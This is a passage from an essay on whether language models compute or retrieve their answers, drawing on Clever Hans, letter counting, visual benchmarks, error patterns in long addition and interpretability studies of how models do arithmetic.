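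This suggests that dogs notice when their own smell has changed, but it doesn't establish whether they recognise the smell as theirs. Cazzolla Gatti's *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back* quotes an objection from Gordon Gallup, who devised the mirror test, and James Anderson. They argued that a dog which recognised the source of the smell should then have sniffed its own body, and that Horowitz reported no such behaviour. Cazzolla Gatti replies that he had reported it himself a year earlier. Horowitz proposed a further control with altered urine from another dog in the same household, to test whether dogs simply notice a change in any familiar smell. Moving a test to another sense can remove an unfair obstacle, but it can also change what the test measures.

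### Anthropodenial and Clever Hans

De Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for the refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals, or animal-like traits in people. He contrasted it with the opposite mistake, anthropomorphism, which is seeing human traits where there are none. He argues largely from common descent that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is often that their mental processes are similar.

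That reasoning does not apply to language models, which share no ancestors with people. They learned to sound human from human writing, so their sounding human is weaker evidence of a shared process than it would be in an ape. The advice to check the test before judging whoever failed it does apply to models. De Waal supports this advice with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which goes too far. If an animal can see the problem, can handle the equipment and wants the food, its failure is some evidence that it lacks the ability.

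An animal can seem cleverer than it is when people overlook one of its senses. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him for years and was not cheating. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out how Hans did it and published his findings in 1907.

In one of Pfungst's experiments, von Osten whispered a number into the horse's ear, and then Pfungst whispered another. Neither man knew the other's number, so neither knew the total. Hans got 3 sums right out of 31. When they repeated the sums and the questioners knew the total, he got 29 right. Pfungst found that people were making small movements without knowing it. They leaned forward after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads rose a little, and he stopped.

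Hans's 28 wrong answers are much better evidence of a missing ability than the gibbons' failure with flat strings. He received the numbers the same way in both versions, and the only change was that he no longer had a person who knew the answer. If he had been adding, this should have made no difference.

Anyone who credits a model with an ability needs to make the same kind of check. A question's wording or its multiple-choice options can give away the answer. For a question about a picture, researchers can remove the picture and see whether the model still answers correctly.

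### The letters in "strawberry"

In 2024 many people noticed that leading chatbots said "strawberry" has two r's, when it has three. The usual explanation is that the models don't receive the word as letters. One of OpenAI's tokenisers splits it into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives only a code number for each piece. The code for "berry" doesn't indicate that the piece contains two r's, just as the code for a block of digits such as 482 doesn't indicate which digits it contains.

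The code numbers a model receives fix a word's spelling exactly, since each one always stands for the same string of letters, but they don't show the letters directly. The model is closer to someone who hears the word "strawberry" spoken than to someone looking at a flower's ultraviolet markings, which give a person no information at all. The listener can't hear that "berry" has a double r, so they have to remember how to spell it.

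Models can also learn spellings from text in which people spell words out, misspell them or put them in alphabetical order. In *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?*, Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) trained simple classifiers on the lists of numbers that several models use to represent tokens. The classifiers could often tell whether a token contained a given letter, and generally did better with larger models.

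Reasoning cannot recover information that a model never receives, such as a picture when the model can read only text, or small print lost when software shrank an image. But a model can work around information that arrives in an awkward form. If it has the codes for "strawberry" and knows how to spell them, it can write the word out as s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y. Each letter then has its own token, so the model only has to count.

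Many models can spell a word out letter by letter, so the missing-sense comparison excuses fewer of their errors than people often suppose. It helps explain why a model that answers at once gets the number wrong, but not why a model still says "two" after writing all ten letters correctly. A critic could add that a sensible person would spell the word out without being told to. That is a fair complaint about the model's choice of method, but a model that succeeds when someone suggests the method has the ability to count.

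Retrieval could even have caused the famous mistake of saying that "strawberry" has two r's. When people ask how to spell the word, they usually want to know whether "berry" has one r or two, so a model may be repeating the familiar answer to that slightly different question. This is only a guess, but it shows why one well-known word is a poor test. The question is now so famous that a correct answer may also be retrieved. An unfamiliar string of letters separated by spaces would test counting better.

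### Pictures that people find easy

Some of critics' best examples of absurd failures now involve pictures. A model that accepts images typically cuts them into small patches and turns these into tokens, which it processes along with the text. It encodes the picture once, whereas a person keeps looking back at it.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether models can do without this repeated looking. Its benchmark, ActiveVision, has 85 pictures of 17 kinds. One task is to count the separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph, and another is to follow a tangled rope and list the labels along it. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 of the 85 right, or 10.6 per cent. Claude Fable 5, which was ahead of most models at reasoning and programming, got 3. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent and took about half a minute per picture.

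Zhang and colleagues also checked for the Clever Hans effect by removing the pictures. GPT-5.5 still got two questions right. It also got two right with the pictures but without extended reasoning, so at that setting it gained nothing measurable from them. At maximum reasoning effort, it got only nine right, at nearly a hundred times the cost. Similarly, Kelly and colleagues found in Humanity's First Exam that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

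When there were more things to count, the models missed a larger share of them. When they had to follow a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two, and on the three tasks where the researchers checked each step, no model completed a single path exactly. These early errors suggest that the models perceived the picture poorly from the start. On the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, models often made dozens of correct moves before going wrong, which is closer to what occasional slips would produce.

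Zhang and colleagues then let three AI agents write and run their own image-analysis programs. The scores rose to between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent. One of the remaining errors is a neat counterexample to premise 2. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, had to count the enclosed areas in a network of beads joined by strands. It used a formula that goes back to Euler:

enclosed areas = strands − beads + 1

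The agent's program found 67 strands and 56 beads, so the agent answered 12. The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, which gives 10. The agent used the right formula and subtracted correctly, but it had misread the picture, partly because its program had trouble with the cobblestones in the background.

But some failures on ActiveVision may not be failures of sight in the ordinary sense. To follow a rope through its crossings, a person or model has to keep track of its place and decide which strand continues, many times over. Zhang and colleagues count this as part of seeing, and decades of vision research support them. A critic could equally call it a procedure that the models can't carry out. The scores can't settle this, because the task requires both seeing the rope and carrying out the procedure.

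Newer models have been doing better on a different set of pictures. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) reports how eight models did on 2,876 questions, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first, answering 65.6 per cent of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts. It scored 84 per cent on tracing lines but only 27.5 per cent on counting, though no other model did better at counting. These figures understate how well models do on ordinary pictures, because the researchers removed questions that were too easy for models. However, allowing three attempts makes the models look more reliable than they are.

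Some of the errors look a lot like retrieval. One picture has a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto". Four models read it three times each, and all twelve answers were "grito", which is Spanish for "shout". The models gave a word one would expect in such a bubble instead of the letters that were there. People make the same mistake when they proofread, so it doesn't show that the models only retrieve, but it does show that familiarity overrode what was in the picture. In another picture, 106 rings matched the colour of a marked one, and the same four models gave totals ranging from 16 to 171.

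Su and colleagues warn that they have not isolated perception as the cause of the wrong answers. A model may have misunderstood the question, reasoned badly or formatted its answer incorrectly, or the AI system that marked the answers may have made a mistake. People could also zoom in on the original pictures, while some of the models received resized copies. Poor perception is therefore only a hypothesis about these failures, as is poor reasoning.

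### The same information in another form

To decide between these hypotheses, an experimenter could give the model the same information in another form and see whether the failure disappears. ActiveVision would suit this test because Zhang and colleagues generated the exact geometry of each puzzle before an image model turned it into a realistic picture. For the beads and strands, the experimenter could give the model a written list of which beads each strand connects. If the model then counted the enclosed areas correctly, the picture had been the obstacle. If it still failed, poor vision would no longer be a good explanation. The agents' programs were only a partial test, since the agents had to extract the information from the picture themselves and often got it wrong.

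As with the code in the analogy tests, the new form must not solve the task for the model. A caption that mentioned ten enclosed areas would give away the answer, as von Osten's head movements did for Hans. For the rope, the model could be given coordinates for each stretch, because it would still have to work out the route, which a list of the labels in order would reveal. Giving some models the new form and others an irrelevant text of the same length would show whether the information itself had helped.

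A failure that persists when the task is presented in a new form is harder to interpret than one that disappears, because the new form may be difficult for other reasons. Few people could find the enclosed areas in a list of 77 strands without first drawing the strands. Trying several forms would help, as would checking that the model can answer simple questions about each one, such as which beads a particular strand connects.

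Many disputed failures involve no pictures. The rules and starting position of the Tower of Hanoi fit into a few lines of text, and the models that failed at eight disks had solved smaller puzzles in the same format, so a missing sense is a poor explanation. When testing a model on long sums, the experimenter can put spaces between the digits so that each gets its own token. If the model copies both numbers correctly but still gets the total wrong, the error must come from what it does with the digits.

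## What the mistakes look like

A wrong total is a clue to what a model did with the digits. The patient who always subtracted the smaller digit from the larger had a habit that would have been missed if the answers had only been marked wrong. A model that recalls stored sums and a model that follows an unreliable procedure are both likely to fail, but they should give different wrong answers.

### One sum and its wrong answers

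Take 386 + 217. The units make 13, so someone adding by hand writes 3 and carries 1. The tens make 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, so they write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds make 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and the total is 603. The way a system works affects which wrong answers it is likely to give:

| How the system works | Likely wrong answer | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Table with this entry missing | None, or an unrelated number such as 1,158 | The system has nothing to go on |
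| Nearest stored example | 604 | It has stored 386 + 218 |
| Rules of thumb | 593 or 613 | The rules settle the last digit and the rough size, but not the middle digit |
| Column procedure with slips | 503 | It lost the carry from the tens column |

One wrong answer is rarely enough to identify the method. For instance, someone who forgot the carry from the units column would also get 593. But a procedure should produce more errors at its hardest steps, and this pattern would show over many sums. The tens column here is a close carry, meaning that it totals 9 or 10 once any incoming carry is included, so a small misjudgement of the total can change whether the system carries. There is no reason to expect a system that returned the nearest stored example to go wrong more often at such columns.

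### Sums of up to 100 digits

Long sums make these explanations easier to tell apart. Suppose a system had stored a trillion sums of 100-digit numbers, spread evenly over the possibilities. The stored sum closest to a new one would typically match only about the first six digits of each number. If the system answered with that stored total, the first few digits would be right and almost all the rest would be wrong.

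In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie and colleagues at Google generated 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits, or 10,000 sums in all. For each pair, they asked every model "What is A + B? Write just the answer". No other prompt they tried raised accuracy significantly. They marked generously, counting a reply as correct if any number in it matched the true total. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B, plus a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

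Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100 per cent as the numbers grew, and most were already making errors at 20 digits. With code, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better, but it still made errors when it didn't use the code or when it miscopied the result.

Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved sideways, as in 3,860 + 217 = 4,077. Bie and colleagues counted an error as misalignment if at least the first six digits matched a shifted sum, which a random answer would do about 0.002 per cent of the time. In a close carry error, the first wrong digit from the left is one too high and the column to its right totals 9, or it is one too low and that column totals 10. The answer 503 above is a close carry error.

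Together, the two kinds accounted for 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest share, at 55.6 per cent. Claude's errors were mostly close carries, while GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were mostly misalignments. Chance can't explain how common the close carry errors were, because only about 2 per cent of random errors would pass as one. About 19 per cent of columns in random sums are close carries, and a wrong digit picked at random has a one in nine chance of being off by one in the right direction.

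One would expect these mistakes from a system that works on columns and sometimes loses its place or misjudges a carry. In sums of 40 to 80 digits, many wrong answers differed from the true total by only a few digits, which would be practically impossible for a system that returned the nearest stored sum. However, more than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither description, and some models occasionally gave answers thousands of digits long.

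On longer sums, GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokeniser cuts a number into blocks of three digits from the left, so a nine-digit number makes three full blocks, but a ten-digit number ends with a block of one digit. Bie and colleagues suggest that these short blocks make it harder to line the numbers up. The sizes of the shifts support a link with tokens. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which appear to tokenise digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to process single digits, usually shifted it by one.

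The models that read single digits tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so reading digits in blocks of three is not necessarily a handicap. The errors may come from mixing blocks of different lengths. Either way, the repeating pattern of errors is hard to explain with a table of whole sums, because a random 60-digit sum is no more likely to be in the table than a random 61-digit one.

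### Chances to slip

Close carries allow a simple calculation. Suppose a model gets every other column right but has a probability p of slipping at each close carry, whatever happened at the others. If a sum has n close carries, the model's chance of getting the whole total right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A random 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries, which gives these results:

| Chance of a slip at each close carry | 20 digits (n = 4) | 50 digits (n = 10) | 100 digits (n = 19) |
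|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 83% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 38% |

A model with a 1 per cent chance of a slip on each digit would get most 20-digit sums right and most 100-digit sums wrong, even though it used the same method for both.

To test the formula, Bie and colleagues picked sums with exactly 15 close carries and set p for each model to match its overall error rate on them. They then checked where the first carry error occurred. If slips are independent, the chance of getting exactly i close carries right before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The models' errors often followed this pattern closely, especially Gemma 3 27B's, but several models slipped less often at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

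Independent slips do not explain the mistakes on every task. Raju and Netrapalli attribute steeper drops in accuracy to errors in picking out the relevant tokens, and they tested a remedy on multiplication. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 482 becomes 4x² + 8x + 2 and each digit is labeled with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Such labels would not help a system that looked up whole products.

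In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest why close carries are hard. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, add three ten-digit numbers at a time, and calculated how strongly the digits to the right of each column push towards a carry. In a simpler sum, 386 + 217, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 13, so the push towards a carry into the hundreds is 9/10 + 13/100 = 1.03. The correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. If the model underestimates the push by more than 0.03, it carries nothing and answers 503 instead of 603. The model's errors did cluster where the push was close to a whole number.

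If this is right, the model estimates its carries instead of working them out from right to left. That makes sense for a system that has to write the leading digits first, but it also makes a column procedure with slips harder to distinguish from a rule of thumb applied to each column.

### Newer models and other sums

*AI-rithmetic* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same test on models from late 2026. Some newer models got every nine-digit multiplication right in *LLM Mental Math*'s June 2026 update, so they are probably better at addition too.

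In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (August 2026) tested models on a wide range of number tasks, including arithmetic, comparisons and counting digits, with whole numbers, decimals and fractions. On longer numbers, GPT-5.4 got only 40.2 per cent of answers exactly right, but it got 65.2 per cent of digits right. If every answer counts equally in the digit score, about 42 per cent of the digits in its wrong answers were correct, compared with about 10 per cent for random digits. Gemini 3 improved from 63.4 to 85.0 per cent on longer numbers when it could reason at length, using about 21 times as many tokens, so limited working was evidently part of the problem. On shorter numbers, though, the extra reasoning lowered its score from 92.5 to 86.4 per cent.

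Mistakes in multiplication can look quite different from mistakes in addition. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems without letting them write out their working. One, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4 per cent right. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 44 per cent by chance. Its wrong answers were only 1.1 per cent off on average. For 47 × 36, which is 1,692, a typical error of this kind would be 1,672.

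Those errors fit rules of thumb better than anything else in the table above. The model seems to get the rough size and the oddness or evenness of a digit right more reliably than the digit itself. Returning a neighbouring product would not produce this pattern, since 48 × 36 is 1,728, which has an even tens digit. But the pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, and Llama and Gemma models of similar size did no better than chance.

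### Sums written in letters

Sceptics have stronger evidence than mistakes in long sums. The occupant of the Summation Room could add just as well with unfamiliar symbols in place of digits. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do the same. Leading models scored between 73.8 and 99.8 per cent on a set of 100,000 sums with numbers of up to 20 digits. The researchers then replaced the digits with letters, such as u for 0, d for 1 and a for 2, so that 386 + 217 = 603 became ire + ady = eui.

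The prompt gave the sum of every pair of letters, described the column method and worked through two examples. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99.8 to 7.5 per cent. Three other models also had very large drops, but they scored above the 7.5 per cent that the paper's summary gives as the upper limit for all the models. Its tables show 9.6 per cent for GPT-4o, 16.1 for DeepSeek-V3, and 56.0 for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasoned before answering.

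Yan and colleagues also looked for sums that a model got right in one order and wrong in the other. By the strictest count, which required the same result on all ten attempts, Llama 3.3 70B did this on 1,771 of 50,000 pairs and Qwen2.5-72B on 25. A method that treats the two numbers differently is a more plausible cause than a lookup table. When the models in AI-rithmetic misaligned a sum, all except GPT-5 nearly always shifted the second number to the right. A table with separate entries for 47 + 35 and 35 + 47 could also produce the inconsistency, but it would need an entry for the sum that the model got right, and no table could hold more than a tiny fraction of all sums of 15-digit numbers.

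Many models also did worse on numbers of four to six digits than on numbers of eight to ten. Yan and colleagues infer from this that models rely on different rules of thumb or memorised fragments at different lengths. They may be right, but the pattern in GPT-5's accuracy, which repeats every three digits, shows that how numbers are split into tokens can also make accuracy uneven.

Yan and colleagues conclude that models add by "pattern matching, not robust rule induction", but they don't claim that models look up whole sums. They say they chose addition partly because its range of inputs is "too vast for memorization".

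One of their follow-up experiments suggests what happened when the scores collapsed. It lists Qwen2.5-7B's scores on sums in letters by length. The last column below shows what a procedure would score if it got each column right 75 per cent of the time, using the middle of each range as the length:

| Digits | Qwen2.5-7B's score | 0.75 to the power of the length |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 55.4% | 56.3% |
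| 4–6 | 24.3% | 23.7% |
| 7–9 | 9.4% | 10.0% |
| 10–12 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| 13–16 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 18–20 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The match is very close, which suggests that the model was working through the columns, as instructed, and getting about one in four wrong. A lookup table could hardly have got half of the shortest sums right, because the assignment of letters to digits was arbitrary. However, the same model scored only 0.6 per cent on letters in the main test. The two experiments must therefore have differed in some way, which is a reason to treat the match with some caution.

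Getting one column in four wrong is still very poor for a system that was given the full method. With ordinary digits, the model's score fell only from 85 to 60 per cent over the same lengths. Much of its skill therefore depended on familiar digits.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

In a short problem that Nezhurina and colleagues call Alice in Wonderland, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They gave GPT-4 four versions with different small numbers, 60 times each, and it was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. Random slips can't explain this difference, because they would have affected all four versions about equally.

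The researchers also checked whether the models could handle the parts of the problem. They kept the first sentence and asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had failed the original question mostly did well on these, so they could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. On the original problem, their wrong answers tended to be the same few numbers, so voting over repeated attempts, which helped models make a million moves in the Tower of Hanoi, would not have fixed the errors.

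There was also evidence of memorisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out after the problem was public, solved it nearly every time but did badly on a similar problem that the researchers had not yet released. To see whether exposure could cause this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its score rose from almost zero to nearly 100 per cent on most versions, but it did poorly on the similar problem. However, it did well when the original problem named Bob instead of Alice, which a store of exact questions would not explain. A template with blanks for the name and numbers, like ELIZA's rules, would explain both results.

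Models trained to reason did better on later versions of the problem. The scores of some, such as DeepSeek-R1, still varied widely between versions, while o3-mini and o1-preview scored above 70 per cent with much less variation. Nezhurina and colleagues could not rule out that those two had seen similar questions in training.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, changes the numbers in school word problems. According to Ni, this alone could lower models' accuracy significantly, and adding an irrelevant detail lowered it by up to 65 per cent in some models. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that the results instead show models such as GPT-4o handling changed numbers well. In Ni's tests, GPT-5.4 scored 96.8 per cent on GSM-Symbolic and 94.3 per cent on a version with an extra clause. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7 per cent on the ordinary version and 85.5 per cent on the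 longer one, which is unexpected if the extra clause makes the problems harder. Gemini 3 scored 26.4 per cent on the ordinary version with minimal reasoning and 78.2 per cent with extended reasoning. A low score on changed numbers may therefore depend on how the tester ran the model as well as on what the model had memorised.

### Unfamiliar bases and correct definitions

Researchers were altering familiar tasks before these benchmarks appeared. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks with changed rules, including two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, a column carries when it reaches nine. For 47 + 35, the units make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The next column makes 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, giving 83. A model that added in base 10 instead would give 82.

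To check that models had understood the instruction, the researchers also asked them which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 40 comes after 38. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that models have some general skill at these tasks but often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer.

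*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines a different gap, between explaining a concept and using it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, fake fronts with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example, and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. When they had to say whether something was an example, they were wrong about 27 per cent of the time. (The paper reports 55 per cent, because it doubles the error rate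 so that guessing scores 100.)

A model may well have memorised many definitions, since they are easy to store. But retrieval poorly explains the tasks the models got right, which included judging examples from poetry competitions held after their training ended.

Mancoridis and colleagues mainly warn against reading too much into a model's success. Exams work for people, they argue, because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, and well-chosen questions can rule these out. Models may misunderstand it in other ways, so a good exam result proves less about them. The same point counts against premise 4, which relies on human patterns to interpret a model's failures. People can also show a gap between explaining a concept and applying it. After his brain injury, the doctor DRC could explain arithmetic operations but got simple sums wrong.

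### Are altered tasks harder for people too?

A drop in a model's score means less if people's scores would drop as well. In another experiment by Yan and colleagues, digits stood for other digits, so that a 0 might mean 1. Qwen2.5-7B got 1.3 per cent of the shortest sums right and none of the longer ones. People would probably also find this harder than letters. In the Stroop effect, people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue, because reading the word interferes. But someone with pen and paper would presumably get most short sums right by translating the digits, adding them and translating back.

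Few of these studies measured how hard people find the altered versions. Wu and colleagues considered difficulty when choosing their number bases, but their extra questions tested whether models understood the instructions, not how well people would do. Nezhurina and colleagues take it as obvious that adults can solve the Alice problem, which is reasonable for such a short problem. Yan and colleagues compare their models with an ideal adder and give no scores for people. Lewis and Mitchell did test people as well as models on analogies with a shuffled alphabet, as did Webb and colleagues.

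Greater difficulty probably does not fully explain a fall from 99.8 to 7.5 per cent when the prompt contains the full method. Such a fall is good evidence of narrow learning, and the Alice experiments suggest that models have memorised some problems or templates. Neither result points to a lookup table, which would also fail on nearly all long sums in ordinary digits. After Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B further on ordinary sums, it got 97.2 per cent of a separate set right but none of the sums in letters. The training may have included some of the test sums in reverse order, but the model had scored 83 per cent before that training. It had learned a way of adding digits that worked on new sums but not in another notation.

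## What has been found inside models that do arithmetic

Qwen2.5-7B's scores show that it had some method for adding digits, but not which method. Scores are even less informative for sums of two numbers below 100, because a small table could hold all of those sums. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out how a model gets such answers.

### Changing a part and predicting the answer

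A network consists largely of small units called neurons, each of which takes a value when the network processes a question. Researchers look for neurons whose values track something useful, such as whether a total is even. They often start by training a simple classifier to read that fact from the neurons, but its success shows only that the information is present. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can pick out a feature or mechanism in a large network even if it contributes little to what the network does.

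A better way to test a hypothesis about what neurons do is to change their values and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Researchers can knock neurons out by setting their values to zero or to an average, or they can copy in values from a different question, which is called patching.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example that involves no arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers suspected that it first identified the state as Texas and then found the capital. When they replaced the model's internal activity for Texas with the activity for California, it answered "Sacramento". A model that had only stored the sentence about Dallas would have had no separate activity for Texas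 to replace. The researchers also found a shortcut leading directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model was both working out the answer and retrieving it.

### Addition on five dials

The most complete explanation of this kind is for the small modular-addition network whose memorised answers interfered with its general method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 68 + 57 is 125, so the answer is 12. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, going through that set 40,000 times, and kept the rest for testing.

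The network soon got all its training sums right and did badly on the others, as a lookup table would. Its accuracy on the others rose sharply, to nearly 100 per cent, only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network added by rotation, as if turning a pointer on a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. It turned each number into a rotation and added two numbers by making one turn and then the other. A full turn leads back to the start, so sums that leave the same remainder when divided by 113 land on the same mark. The network used five such dials, on which each unit moves the pointer by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks respectively.

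The 14-mark dial handles 68 + 57 like this:

1. The number 68 turns the pointer by 68 × 14 = 952 marks, which is eight full turns and 48 marks.
2. The number 57 turns it by 57 × 14 = 798 marks, which is seven full turns and 7 marks.
3. Together, they leave the pointer at mark 55.
4. The network compares this with where each possible answer would leave the pointer. The answer 12 turns it by 168 marks, which is one full turn and 55 marks, so it matches exactly.

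Each possible answer scores the cosine of the angle between the two positions, which is 1 for an exact match and close to −1 for opposite sides of the dial. On this dial the answer 20 does almost as well as 12, because it leaves the pointer at mark 54. The other dials separate them. If all five count equally, the scores are:

| Answer | 14 marks | 35 marks | 41 marks | 42 marks | 52 marks | Total |
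|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 13 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The network represents each rotation by a sine and a cosine, and combines two rotations with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Nobody programmed this method, so Nanda and colleagues had to check that the network used it. Its predictions got much worse when they removed any one of the five dials from its output, and slightly better when they removed everything except the dials. They also replaced the values of 433 of the 512 neurons in one layer with values from their own formulas, and accuracy did not change. By the working definition above, this network computes its answers, because it applies the same few operations to every pair of numbers and correctly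 answers thousands of sums that were not in its training set.

#### A method hidden by stored answers

The researchers also used the dials to see what had happened before the sudden improvement. At various points in training, they removed everything except the five dials and measured how well the network did. They also removed just the dials and tested the network on its training sums.

For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training sums and did not use the dials. From then until about pass 9,400, the stripped network improved, while the whole network still did badly on new sums. Removing the dials also hurt performance on the training sums more and more, so the network was relying less on memory even for sums it had memorised. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the stored answers faded and accuracy on new sums rose sharply. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a follow-up,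 describes the general method as "heavily hampered" by noise from the memorised answers until those answers faded.

This experiment also gives sceptics some support. The stored answers faded because the training included a penalty on large connection strengths. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never got past memorising. So a neural network can be close to a lookup table, depending on how its developers trained it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) adds that different training settings can lead small networks to different mechanisms for the same task. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of why rotation emerges at all in two-layer networks that start from random values.

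### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add from ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues traced how it answers 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the total, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a result near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the total ends in 5. Together these give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

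This is very close to the pair of rules of thumb that gave 84 for 58 + 26. The last-digit path is a small lookup table of single-digit sums, which the model has memorised, as most people have. But the model uses its entries in many different settings. The entry for 6 + 9 was also active when the model read a table of astronomical observations and had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes.

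The activity for 6 + 9 appeared again when the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this activity with the activity for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is what one would expect if the model was using the table to work out the last digit of the year.

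The model can also use a retrieved sum as a step in a longer calculation. When it works out (4 + 5) × 3, the activity for 4 + 5 pushes it towards answering 9. But other activity indicates that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 to get 27.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59. Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when the researchers traced the sum in this conversation, they found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, and learned to add separately. A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it added, whether the account makes the model look clever or stupid.

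The traced paths are limited evidence because the researchers traced them in a simplified copy of the model, which does not match the original perfectly. They found the results satisfying for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and the examples they published were successes. The change from 1995 to 1998 is stronger evidence because they made it in the original model.

### Two descriptions of the same models

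In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models whose inner workings are public on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

All three models represented numbers partly by positions on dials, much as the small network did, but these dials repeated every 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 47, the ten-dial is at 7, the two-dial is at 1 because the number is odd, and the hundred-dial is almost halfway round. The models also placed each number along a line by size. A path that circles while moving along a line is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark say the models represent numbers as a helix.

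To test whether GPT-J represents numbers as a helix when it adds, researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its representation of that number with the one the helix formula gives for the right number. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.2 points. Copying in the model's own representation of the right number raised it by up to 8.3, while a formula with the same number of terms but no periodic terms raised it by only 3.1. The helix therefore captures most of what the model uses for addition. It worked less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

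Kantamneni and Tegmark then followed the sum through GPT-J. A few components copy the two helices to the end of the question, the middle layers turn them into a helix for the total, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer. The researchers call this the "Clock" algorithm, after the method of the small networks. But their account has a serious gap, because they could not isolate the step that does the adding, where the two helices become one. They only suspect that the model uses trigonometric identities there.

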